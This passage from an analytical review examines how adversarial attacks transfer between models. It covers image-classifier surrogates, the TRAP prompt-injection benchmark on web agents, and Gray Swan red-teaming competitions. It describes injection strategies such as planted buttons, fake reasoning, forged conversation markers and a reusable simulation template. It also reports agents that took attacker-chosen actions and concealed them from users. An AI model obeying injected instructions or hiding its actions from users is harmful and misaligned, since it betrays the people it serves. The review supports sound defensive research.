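- c_G is a distance along the target's gradient. An attack that moves the image at least this far is certain to fool the target.

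Smoothness enters through the last two terms:

c_F = the minimum over images of (m_F − ½σ_Fε²) / ‖∇ℓ_F‖

c_G = the maximum over images of (m_G + ½σ_Gε²) / ‖∇ℓ_G‖

In each formula, ‖∇ℓ‖ is the length of the loss gradient and σ is the model's largest curvature on any image. The margin m is the lowest loss for any wrong label on the altered image, minus the loss for the correct label on the original.

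The bound comes from comparing how far an attack moves the image along each model's gradient. An attack that fools the surrogate must move the image at least c_F along the surrogate's gradient. The image may move less along the target's gradient, which points in a different direction, but the difference is at most ε√(2 − 2S). If the image still moves at least c_G along the target's gradient, the attack fools the target too. A smoother surrogate has a larger c_F, and more similar gradients reduce the lost distance, so both raise the lower bound.

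The floor is too low to predict real transfer rates. Suppose neither model makes errors on ordinary images and the attack always fools the surrogate. Since c_F can't exceed ε, and c_G can't be much below zero if the target is nearly certain about at least one image, the floor is at most about

1 − √(2 − 2S)

With the cosine of 0.6 from the example, the bound is about 11%. For cosines below 0.5, it is negative and guarantees nothing. The average similarity between a standard ResNet-18 and a standard VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 was 0.141, yet 71% of attacks transferred from one to the other at 8/255. The bound shows whether each factor raises or lowers transfer, but the evidence that the two factors matter comes from the experiments.

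### Why more training eventually hurts

Adversarial training makes a model smoother because it penalises sharp increases in loss near each training image. Where the loss is already at a minimum, the slope is zero and only curvature is left, so

worst nearby loss ≈ ordinary loss + ½σr²

where r is the training budget. Doubling r quadruples the weight on curvature. In the team's measurements, smoothness improved quickly at small training budgets and then levelled off, because the models were already very smooth.

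Similarity to standard models declined gradually as the training budget grew. The team argues that this happens because adversarial images lie outside the range of natural photographs, so a model trained on them learns from different data than a standard target does. A larger budget moves the training images further from that range. At small budgets, the gain in smoothness outweighs the small loss of similarity, but at larger budgets the loss outweighs the gain.

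The team supported this explanation by changing the training data in other ways. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, reduced the surrogate's gradient similarity to a standard VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.036. Transfer to that kind of target at 8/255 fell from 71% to 38% with light use of CutMix and to 16% with heavy use, even though CutMix made the surrogates more accurate on ordinary images. Changing the training data can therefore make a surrogate much worse, but this is only indirect evidence about adversarial images. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain of its labels, made surrogates smoother but still reduced transfer, so smoothness alone isn't enough.

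If this account is right, an attacker should do even better by making a surrogate smooth without changing its data. The team tried penalising large gradients during training. On ImageNette at 8/255, one such penalty raised average success to 70%, compared with 58% for slight adversarial training. Adding a method that steers training towards flatter solutions raised it to 77%. The best surrogates in the study were therefore not adversarially trained, although gradient penalties can also add some robustness.

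This explanation agrees with Springer's about why transfer falls but not about why it first rises. Springer's team thinks it rises because a slightly robust model has more in common with other models, while here the gain comes mainly from smoothness. The gradient measurements favour smoothness, since the similarity between a slightly robust ResNet-18's gradients and the standard VGG-16's was 0.139, almost the same as the standard surrogate's 0.141. But those gradients were measured only on the unaltered image, and features that matter later in the attack might still overlap more.

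### When the target is robust too

When the target is robust, adversarially training the surrogate can improve both its smoothness and its gradient similarity to the target. Slight adversarial training raised the surrogate's gradient similarity to an adversarially trained VGG-16 from 0.131 to 0.178. Against a CIFAR-10 target adversarially trained with a small budget of 0.05, 70% of attacks transferred from a surrogate trained with the same budget, compared with 22% from a standard surrogate.

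Springer's team saw a similar pattern on ImageNet with five targets trained with a budget of 3. Targeted attacks from standard surrogates failed to transfer to these targets, but success rose substantially as the surrogates became more robust. Fenaux and colleagues compared ten robust CIFAR-10 surrogates and found no such trend.

Wang and colleagues offer a possible reason for the similarity. In their robust classifiers, most pixels had almost no effect on the loss, and the sensitive ones clustered on the object in the photograph, even across different architectures. In standard classifiers, the sensitive pixels were scattered and agreed much less between models. PGD attacks at 4/255 transferred from a robust ResNet-50 to three other robust networks 4.5% of the time, and from a standard ResNet-50 to standard versions of those networks 2.8% of the time. Both rates are low, but attacks transferred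 more often between the robust networks, even though those networks are harder to fool directly.

### Recent tests

*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) reproduced the rise and fall by varying the training budget of a ResNet-50 while keeping the attack fixed. Its other results bear on the dispute about standard targets. On ImageNet at 16/255, attacks from two robust surrogates succeeded 76% and 82% of the time, compared with 44% for attacks from a standard one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the order reversed, with 84% for the standard surrogate and 25% and 29% for two robust ones.

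The CIFAR-10 result is compatible with the earlier finding that robustness helps there, because the two studies used surrogates with different amounts of robustness. The surrogates in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* had only a small training budget, and at the same attack budget, their attacks succeeded 87% of the time against the same two target architectures. Jiang and Chen's robust surrogates were published models built to withstand much stronger attacks. The attack methods differed slightly, but a gap of nearly 60 points suggests that the amount of robustness matters a great deal even at the same attack budget.

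Jiang and Chen also found that a common attack technique, input diversity, can hide a robust surrogate's advantage. It randomly shrinks and pads the image at each step so that the attack doesn't depend too closely on one version of it. On ImageNet, this raised the standard surrogate's success from 44% to 59% and lowered the robust one's from 76% to 66%, cutting the robust surrogate's lead from 32 points to 7. They suggest, but haven't established, that resizing averages out noise in the gradient while also skewing its direction. A robust model's gradient has little noise to remove, so resizing would skew it without much benefit.

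Springer's attack included input diversity, which may have made the more robust surrogates look worse than they were. Input diversity can't explain the whole decline, because the tests on commercial services and Jiang and Chen's own comparison of training budgets also showed a decline without it.

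## The same 630 injections tried on six web agents

The image studies built new attacks on each surrogate. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested the same 630 prompt injections on AI agents using six different models. Injections that worked on GPT-5, the model with the lowest attack success rate, also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average. Injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the model with the highest attack success rate, averaged 39.1% on the other five.

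Much of this apparently strong evidence for downward transfer follows from how transfer rates are calculated. When every model faces the same attacks, the ratio between the two transfer rates for any pair of models must equal the ratio between their ASRs.

### How TRAP works

The agents worked on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, LinkedIn and Amazon. Each site had three ordinary tasks, such as finding a deadline in an email or summarising complaints in restaurant reviews. The team planted each injection somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as a review or the location field of a calendar event. Each injection combined one of seven techniques for persuading people, such as an appeal to authority, with one of five for manipulating language models, such as supplying fake reasoning steps. Pairing each of the 35 resulting templates with each of the 18 tasks gives 630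 combinations.

An injection succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to the attacker's site. This avoids judging whether an agent that obeyed the attacker then did the job properly. The team also measured how many of the 18 tasks each agent completed when there was no injection.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Successful injections | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 80 | 13% |
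| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 104 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 128 | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 171 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 192 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 273 | 43% |

Korgul and colleagues give exact counts for GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1. The other three counts follow from the transfer rates, and all six add up to the paper's total of 948.

All six models date from 2025, and newer ones resist fixed injections much better. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on AgentDojo, and injections with a fixed goal succeeded on the first try at most 2.2% of the time. Injections whose goal was close to the user's task succeeded more often, 3% to 16% of the time when the aim was an incorrect result. If 1% of attacks succeeded, 630 injections would produce about six successes, too few for a useful transfer matrix.

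The percentages in the transfer matrix below cover only injections that worked on the source model. The models are listed from lowest to highest ASR.

| Source | GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Claude | GPT-OSS | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 73.8 | 90.0 | 81.2 | 78.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 | 56.7 | – | 77.9 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 76.9 |
| Claude | 56.2 | 63.3 | – | 69.5 | 71.9 | 83.6 |
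| GPT-OSS | 38.0 | 41.5 | 52.0 | – | 67.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini | 32.8 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 59.9 | – | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.0 | 29.3 | 39.2 | 47.6 | 53.5 | – |

Korgul and colleagues describe the attacks that break the strongest model as approximately a subset of those that break weaker ones. Of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5, 63 also worked on Gemini, but 17 failed, even though more than twice as many injections worked on Gemini overall.

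### One overlap, two percentages

Of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5 and the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1, 71 worked on both. The transfer rate is therefore 71 out of 80, or 88.8%, from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1, and 71 out of 273, or 26.0%, in the other direction. Both figures match the matrix.

In general, let n_A and n_B be the numbers of injections that work on models A and B, and let n_AB be the number that work on both. Then

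rate from A to B = n_AB / n_A

rate from B to A = n_AB / n_B

Dividing the first by the second cancels the overlap:

(rate from A to B) / (rate from B to A) = n_B / n_A = ASR of B / ASR of A

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the ratio is 273/80, or about 3.4. All 15 pairs in the matrix fit this identity to within rounding. The same arithmetic explains why most professional basketball players are tall but very few tall people play professionally.

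The ratio stays at 3.4 however much the two models' weaknesses overlap, as long as they overlap at all:

| Overlap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | Injections that work on both | GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chance alone would give | about 35 | 43% | 13% |
| Observed | 71 | 89% | 26% |
| Every GPT-5 success also works on DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 100% | 29% |

When the same injections are tried on two models, the ratio of the two transfer rates equals the ratio of the models' ASRs, so the rate is always higher towards the model with the higher ASR. Here, attacks would appear to transfer downward more than three times as well as upward even if success on one model were unrelated to success on the other. TRAP therefore can't show that there is anything special about the downward direction. The ratios no longer have to match when people write attacks for particular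 models, as they did in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied.

The favoured direction of transfer can also depend on small changes in wording. On a food-delivery task, the 35 generic injections worked on DeepSeek-R1 23% of the time and never on Gemini. When the team lightly reworded them to mention the user's task, they worked on Gemini 31% of the time and on DeepSeek-R1 20%. The favoured direction would then reverse. The samples are small, but they show why "robust" has to refer to a stated set of attacks.

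### What the overlap does show

The overlap itself is informative. DeepSeek-R1 fell for 43% of all the injections, so a random 80 of them would have included about 35 that worked on it. The 80 that worked on GPT-5 included 71. Lift measures this difference by dividing the transfer rate by the target's ASR:

lift = (rate from A to B) / (ASR of B)

The lift from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 is 88.8/43.3, and in the other direction it is 26.0/12.7, both about 2.05. Lift is always the same in both directions when the models face the same attacks, and a lift of 1 means the overlap is no greater than chance. In TRAP, it ranges from about 1.8 to 4.5 across the 15 pairs, so injections that work on one agent are much more likely than average to work on another. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used a similar comparison with chance to test whether image classifiers and people make mistakes on the same images.

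Comparing lift across targets is misleading, though, because lift has a ceiling that varies by pair. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies pairs of models that accept the same false claims, and notes that shared errors can't outnumber the errors of the more accurate model. Likewise, at most 80 injections can work on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, so their lift can't exceed 630/273, or about 2.3. The lift between GPT-5 and Claude is 4.4, but its ceiling is 4.9. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes a similar limit on a related measure, which can't be high when two classifiers differ substantially in accuracy.

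Gorbett and colleagues correct for the ceiling by dividing the excess over chance by the largest excess possible. On this scale, 0 is chance level and 1 means that every injection that works on the more robust model also works on the less robust one. The value is 0.80 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.87 for GPT-5 and Claude. The average is about 0.76 for the five pairs that include GPT-5 and about 0.6 for the other ten.

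For every target in TRAP, the injections that had worked on GPT-5 had a higher success rate than those that had worked on any other model. This doesn't follow from the identity, and it is the best evidence in TRAP that attacks which beat a robust model are unusually general. But nobody developed the injections on GPT-5, so the likely explanation is that counting only its successes keeps the strongest injections. It also discards many that would have worked elsewhere. Of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5, 71 (89%) also worked on DeepSeek-R1, compared with 146 (76%) of the 192 that worked on Gemini.

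One source of that strength is that buttons worked much better than links. They accounted for 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5 and 191 of the 273 on DeepSeek-R1. In a controlled test on one email task, Claude clicked 46% of the buttons and 6% of the links. If half of the 630 injections used each form, as the design implies, this difference alone would raise the expected overlap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 35 to about 47. The other 24 or so shared successes must have another cause, such as tasks that leave any agent more exposed.

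Chance also affects the matrix. The team ran the full set only once, and Gemini clicked an injection in one run but ignored it in another with the same set-up. Three runs on a sample of 120 tasks gave ASRs within 3% of each other, but a stable total doesn't mean that the same injections worked each time. Some of the nine injections that worked on GPT-5 and failed on DeepSeek-R1 might have worked on a second try. Running each model twice would show how often its own successes repeat, and that rate would be a better baseline for transfer than 100%.

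### The odd case of Llama 4 Maverick

Llama 4 Maverick has the second-lowest attack success rate in TRAP, lower than Claude's, but it completed only 22% of the harmless tasks, while every other model completed at least 61%. TRAP counts an agent as having resisted even if it got lost before reaching the injection or got stuck in a loop without clicking. Across the six models, 639 of the 3,780 runs hit the 35-step limit after the agent encountered the injected text.

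Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, show how to separate the two explanations. They paired each attack on a web agent with a harmless task that required the same interaction, such as clicking a download button. If the agent completed neither, they left the attack out of the ASR, because the attack's failure was little evidence that the agent was secure.

TRAP has no such pairs, but its harmless tasks allow a rough version of the correction. Llama's 22% success rate on them corresponds to four of the 18 tasks, or 140 of the 630 combinations. If a failed injection counts as resistance only on those four tasks, Llama's ASR rises from 17% to between 43% and 74%, depending on how many of its 104 clicks came on tasks it could complete. GPT-5's ASR barely changes, at 13% to 14%. The correction makes Llama's second place doubtful, though it is probably too harsh, since an agent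 may notice and ignore an injection before failing the task for another reason.

Other tests support the same conclusion. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tried ordinary plain-text injections on six models as a baseline for its own attack. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest ASR on the InjecAgent test, at 50.1%, but only 1.0% on AgentDojo, where an attack counts only if the agent carries out every step. Llama completed just 22.8% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. *AgentDojo* (2024) had already found that models with low scores on ordinary tasks often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection works.

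Poor navigation may not fully explain why Llama resisted injections. When Korgul's team moved the injections around the LinkedIn copy, Llama clicked them in a profile's About section but not in the recommendations on the same profile, where DeepSeek-R1 often did. Llama could clearly find the profile, so something else must have protected it, at least on that site.

A model's resistance to attacks also depends on the agent framework it runs in. *Harness Matters* found that GPT-4o resisted 84% of attacks in one framework and 43% in another. TRAP ran all six models in a single framework, so its ASRs may not hold in others.

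If Llama's low ASR does come largely from incompetence, it distorts the transfer matrix. On average across targets, 70.4% of the injections that worked on Llama also worked elsewhere, a rate second only to GPT-5's. Transfer from Llama to Claude was 77.9%, compared with 63.3% from Claude to Llama. Ranking by ASR treats Llama as the more robust model, so these figures show stronger downward transfer. If Claude is actually more robust, they show stronger upward transfer.

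## Red-teaming competitions against AI agents

In TRAP, every agent faced the same injections, but in a red-teaming competition people choose a model, write attacks for it, and rework the ones that fail. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, ran two large competitions against AI agents, in 2025 and 2026. In both, attacks that had beaten robust models transferred better than those that had beaten weak ones.

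That is good evidence that attacks which beat a robust agent are unusually general. It is weaker evidence that attacking a robust agent produces general attacks, because participants could develop an attack on a weak agent and then use it on a robust one.

### How the 2026 competition worked

In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) describe a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some agents used tools such as email or smart-home controls, some wrote code, and some operated a computer through its screen.

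A participant picked a scenario and a model whose name the organisers had hidden, then wrote text to be inserted into something the agent would read. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, information that real attackers usually lack. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The participant had to get the assistant to post a one-star review and tell the user that it had posted the five-star one.

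An attack had to pass two checks. A program tested whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by comparing its tool call with the target call. A language model then read the agent's final turn, without seeing the injection, and scored whether the agent had concealed the harmful action from the user. The participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or about 3%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%.

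"Robust" here depends partly on the second check, which tests whether the model conceals the harmful action from the user. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and satisfied the concealment check in about 53% of those, compared with about 2% and 24% for Opus. The seventeenfold gap between their attack success rates therefore combines a roughly eightfold gap in obeying the attacker with a twofold gap in hiding the action from the user.

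### The transfer matrix

To measure transfer, the team removed duplicates from the successful attacks and sampled up to nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario, which gave 2,679 attacks. The team ran each attack once on all 13 models, including the one it had originally succeeded against, and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a non-thinking version of Kimi K2. The team did not run the computer-use attacks on models that can't read images.

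| Source | Attacks rerun | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (its own attacks) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks found on less robust models very rarely worked on Opus. Of all the attacks in the set, 2.5%, or about 67, succeeded against it. At least 22 of those were found on Opus itself and at least 18 on Sonnet 4.5. That leaves at most 27 successes among the 2,485 attacks found on the other eleven models, or about 1%.

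Upward transfer was more common further down the ranking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, summarises the result in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* as transfer from more robust models to less robust ones "but not the other way around". Read literally, that is too strong, because attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, although the Claude family resisted the transferred attacks best overall.

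Much of the gap between the two directions comes from how vulnerable the targets are. Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, fell to 53% of all the attacks, regardless of which model they were found on. Attacks found on Opus can't have done much better than that against Qwen, since their highest success rate on any model was 81%.

The source matters more when the target is robust. Only 16% of all the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with at least 44% of those found on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks from more robust sources worked more often on nearly every target, including within the most robust group. This answers a question that TRAP could only partly address, because many of these attacks came from people trying to beat a particular model.

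The asymmetry between Opus and Qwen is also larger than a shared pool of attacks would produce. With a shared pool, as in TRAP, the ratio of the transfer rates would equal the ratio of the ASRs, which is at most about 17 because Qwen's ASR was at most 8.5%. At least 44% of the attacks that worked on Opus also worked on Qwen, so at least 2.6% of the 276 attacks that worked on Qwen, or about seven, should have worked on Opus. The reported rate rounds to zero, so at most one did.

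A simple explanation is that people stop improving an attack once it works. They can stop sooner on a weak model, so the attacks they submit against it are often just strong enough to break it.

Dziemian and colleagues put more weight on the kind of weakness involved. They suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit fundamental flaws in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler strategies. Their own analysis of strategies gives this limited support. Claude and GPT models were especially susceptible to forging the markers that separate parts of a conversation, which was also among the three strategies that transferred best. But those three transferred only about 30% of the time, compared with 27% for fake reasoning, the most successful strategy in the competition. Differences that small can't account for rates of 44% to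 81%, so the broad strategy labels mostly don't capture what makes the Opus attacks general.

### Attacks carried up from easier models

Participants could develop an attack on an easy model and then try it on harder ones. If most of the Opus attacks came about that way, we would expect them to succeed elsewhere, because participants tried them on Opus after they had worked on an easier model. The matrix would also show the wrong direction of transfer, because it treats the model an attack was submitted against as the source. An attack developed on Qwen and later used on Opus actually transferred upward, from the weaker model to the more robust one.

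Participants clearly reused attacks. One person contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks that all presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time participants discovered templates like this. About 50 people accounted for roughly 88% of all activity, so a few participants' habits could shape the whole matrix.

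Hiding the models' names keeps participants from singling out Opus by reputation, but they can still notice that one hidden model keeps resisting and save their best attacks for it.

Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition, so nobody could have tuned an attack on it. The attacks that had beaten Opus still worked on it at almost three times the average rate or better, so they generalize to a model outside the competition. But an attack that someone had refined on several easier models before trying it on Opus would probably do well on Gemini 3 Pro too.

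The submission logs could largely settle this. For each of the 44 attacks, an analyst could check whether the same participant had earlier submitted similar text against another model, then compare the attacks that had earlier versions with those that began on Opus. According to Dziemian, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI receive the full dataset. The paper notes that participants may have converged on similar templates because they knew the same techniques, but its transfer analysis doesn't separate attacks by the model they began on. A future competition could avoid the problem by giving each participant only one model to attack.

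### The 13 scenarios where Opus failed

Another possible explanation is the mix of scenarios. The main competition used 37 scenarios, and an earlier pilot round used the other four. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and Opus in only 13.

Those 13 scenarios were probably easier for attackers whichever model they faced. If so, the attacks that beat Opus would come mostly from easy scenarios, while the attacks that beat weak models would also come from scenarios where nobody beat Opus. That would raise the transfer rates from Opus and lower the rates to it, even if the attacks were equally good. Sampling up to nine attacks from each scenario adds to the effect, because it spreads a weak model's attacks across hard and easy scenarios. This could also explain some of the missing transfer from Qwen to Opus.

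Comparing sources within those 13 scenarios would show how much of the gradient remains, but the published matrix pools all the scenarios. This is less of a concern for the 2025 competition, because its organisers had attacks from almost every pairing of a model and a scenario.

### Small samples and unreliable attacks

The matrix is based on only 44 attacks, and some cells use even fewer. Both ends of the range, 44% and 81%, must come from smaller sets because neither is a possible share of 44. Those sets are probably for models that skipped the computer-use attacks. Even with all 44 attacks, a measured rate of 44% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 59%. The real uncertainty is wider because several attacks may come from the same scenario or the same person.

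The main contrast still holds despite this, since even 30% is far above the 1% or so in the other direction. But the differences between Opus's rates on similar targets may not mean much, and the comparison between Opus and Sonnet 4.5 as sources is shaky for the same reason.

Many attacks also failed when the team reran them on the model they had originally beaten. But at least half of the attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again, about the same as for weak models such as Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Dziemian and colleagues argue convincingly that the successes against Opus were not mostly luck, even though it had resisted 99.5% of attempts, because lucky successes would have repeated far less often. Given how often attacks repeat, the 44–81% means that attacks that beat Opus may work on some other models about as reliably as they do on Opus.

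The rankings are less stable among the weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest ASR in the competition, but only 45% of the rerun attacks worked on it, fewer than on Qwen3 VL or Nova 1 Premier. This is partly because Gemini did especially badly at computer use, where its ASR was 16.2%. Its competition score may also be inflated because the competition counted every successful use of the same attack, while the rerun set removed duplicates. The matrix orders models by competition ASR, and a different measure would reorder the bottom rows but leave Opus at the top.

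The team released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL but not on any closed model, about a third of Qwen's attacks if all 95 come from the 276 in the matrix. Dziemian describes them as safe to publish because they hadn't worked on the closed models. But the team ran each attack only once per model. An attack with a 5% chance of working on each of the ten closed models would fail on all ten about 60% of the time, if the runs were independent. Some of the 95 may therefore work on a closed model occasionally, and the test couldn't cover models that came out later.

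### Who ran the competition

Several developers of the tested models contributed to the study. Anthropic proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design and the paper. Meta helped develop the scenarios and advised on hosting SecAlign 70B, one of the 13 models. OpenAI commented on the paper. Gray Swan, which hosted the competition and wrote the report, sells this kind of testing, and the results make such testing look necessary.

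The paper discloses the developers' roles. The scope for bias was limited because participants didn't know which model they were attacking and a program checked whether the harmful action had taken place. Developers could still have influenced the results through the choice of scenarios, since models differ in which settings they handle well. It is harder to see how that would create a gradient in transfer across so many sources, but the size of Opus's lead deserves more caution because Anthropic makes Opus.

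### The 2025 competition

The earlier competition was larger, and its results support the same conclusion. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Participants could attack an agent by talking to it directly or by hiding instructions in material it read. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the competition.

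The team filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and sampled up to five for each pairing of a model and a scenario, which gave 4,700 attacks. It then tested them on 19 models, including some that weren't in the competition. The matrix has three main patterns:

- **Sources:** attacks that had beaten robust models tended to work on less robust ones. The rows for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had some of the highest transfer rates.
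- **Targets:** some models were vulnerable to attacks from almost anywhere, especially o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B.
- **Families:** models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to share weaknesses.

In a talk about the competition, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

The same gradient therefore appears, and the mix of scenarios is much less likely to explain it. With 22 models, 44 scenarios and up to five attacks per pairing, the set could hold at most 4,840 attacks. It held 4,700, so if all 22 models supplied attacks, both robust and weak models must have contributed almost a full set from nearly every scenario. Sample sizes were also nearly equal, at a little over 200 attacks per source model.

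But the carrying-up objection is at least as strong here. Gray Swan put $86,000 of the $171,800 in prizes into leaderboards for total breaks, which rewarded people for using a successful attack on as many models as possible. The organisers added o3 late in the competition and warn that this may have inflated its ASR. By then, participants had had weeks to work out which attacks succeeded on other models. The attacks on o3 were among the best at transferring, but carrying up would produce that result whether or not o3 was especially robust.

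Flaws in the judging could have a similar effect. In one scenario, participants had to make an agent speak French, which its instructions forbade. Someone got past the judge by asking the agent to repeat "week-end", a word that French borrowed from English. Robust and weak agents alike have little reason to refuse this request, so the "attack" would transfer almost everywhere without exploiting a shared weakness. Such loopholes may be more common among successes against robust models, because real attacks on those models are harder to find. The stricter judge should have removed some of them, but Zou and colleagues don't show how many remained or which models they came from.

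Gray Swan later used attacks from this competition to test newer models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results that appear to come from that benchmark. Single attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, but at least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases after ten attempts and 63% after 100. So even when upward transfer is unlikely on any one attempt, someone with a large collection of old attacks can still succeed. A random collection would probably do worse, because Gray Swan had selected attacks that worked on several models.

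### Later rounds in 2026

Gray Swan planned to repeat the newer competition every quarter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a benchmark from the first quarter of 2026, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The published results compare target models but don't separate attacks by the model they were found on, so they can't show whether attacks still transfer more from robust models to weak ones than the reverse. The organisers kept attacks that had transferred well, so even results for every pair of source and target models would overstate how often a typical attack transfers.

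The results do show that few of these selected attacks work on the most robust recent models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. Opus 5 was the most robust model compared, so its figures are a fair measure of how well attacks transfer upward from older models.

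If every attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had the same 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The actual rate was about half that, which suggests that successes cluster in certain scenarios. Successful attacks on a robust model would then come disproportionately from the easier scenarios, as they seem to have done for Opus 4.5.

Anthropic also describes a one-week bug bounty with 11 new scenarios, in which Gray Swan again hid the models' names. People attacked the models directly and succeeded in 0.19% of attempts against both Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compared with up to 14.29% for other models. Each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario for each model. This rule stopped people from inflating a model's ASR by repeating a successful attack, but they could still try an attack that worked on one model against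 another.

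## Attacks generated automatically against hardened and undefended language models

In the red-teaming competitions, the recorded source of an attack may be wrong, because participants could reuse attacks they had developed on easier models. Automated attacks mostly avoid this problem, because researchers choose which model the program develops them on. In the closest comparison so far, attacks developed on an undefended model worked 4% of the time on a hardened version of it, while attacks developed on the hardened version worked 99% of the time on the undefended one. But most of that gap comes from the weakness of the undefended target, and the attacks developed on the best-defended version of a model weren't the most general.

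### What a transfer ratio above 1 means

The jailbreak survey *SoK* includes a transfer test of 13 attack methods. For each method, the team built prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B) and tried them on three targets (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). It then calculated

transfer ratio = success rate on the target / success rate on the source

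Both rates count every prompt, including those that failed on the source. Ten methods had an average ratio below 1. The three exceptions were PAIR (1.34), in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target's answers; Flip (1.32), which rearranges the text of a request; and DrAttack (2.62), which disguises a request using a human-designed strategy.

*SoK* suggests that prompts refined against a well-defended source may fail there and still get past a weaker target, but any prompts would do better on an easier target. If a set of prompts works 10% of the time on one model and 30% on another, the ratio is 3 even if someone wrote the prompts without using either model. To tell the two explanations apart, the team would need each method's success rate when used directly on the target, but the ten models it attacked directly include none of the three targets.

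The averages are also misleading. The source figures below are averages of the survey's reported rates for direct attacks on the four source models.

| Method | Average success on sources | Average success on targets | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 39.0% | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| Flip | 43.9% | 22.9% | 1.32 |
| DrAttack | 26.1% | 11.4% | 2.62 |

All three methods worked less often on the targets than on the sources, but their average ratios exceed 1, probably because dividing by a very low source rate gives a very high ratio. For example, DrAttack succeeded only 2.5% of the time on Claude. If its prompts had worked on the targets 11.4% of the time regardless of source, the ratio for Claude would have been 4.6 and the average about 1.5, with the other three ratios all below 1.

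DrAttack's actual ratio is higher than 1.5, possibly because its Claude prompts transferred unusually well or because the transfer test used different runs from the direct attacks. Flip's ratio of 1.32 is too high to come from the published source rates, no matter how its successes were divided among the four sources.

The ratio is a poor guide for an attacker. The method that worked best on the targets, at 43%, had a ratio of 0.46 because it had succeeded at least 96% of the time on three of the four sources. DrAttack had the highest ratio but worked on the targets about a quarter as often as that method.

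### One model in three versions

Comparing versions of a single model removes many of these differences. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) used three versions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The first had no added defence. The second had SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user's instructions over answers that follow injected ones. The third had the team's own defence, Heads of Security (HoS), which keeps the model's weights unchanged and adds learned gates that mostly reduce the model's attention to untrusted text.

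The team trained a separate attacker against each version, using a method called RL-Hammer:

1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes several injections for the same harmful goal.
2. The target model reads each injection while using its tools.
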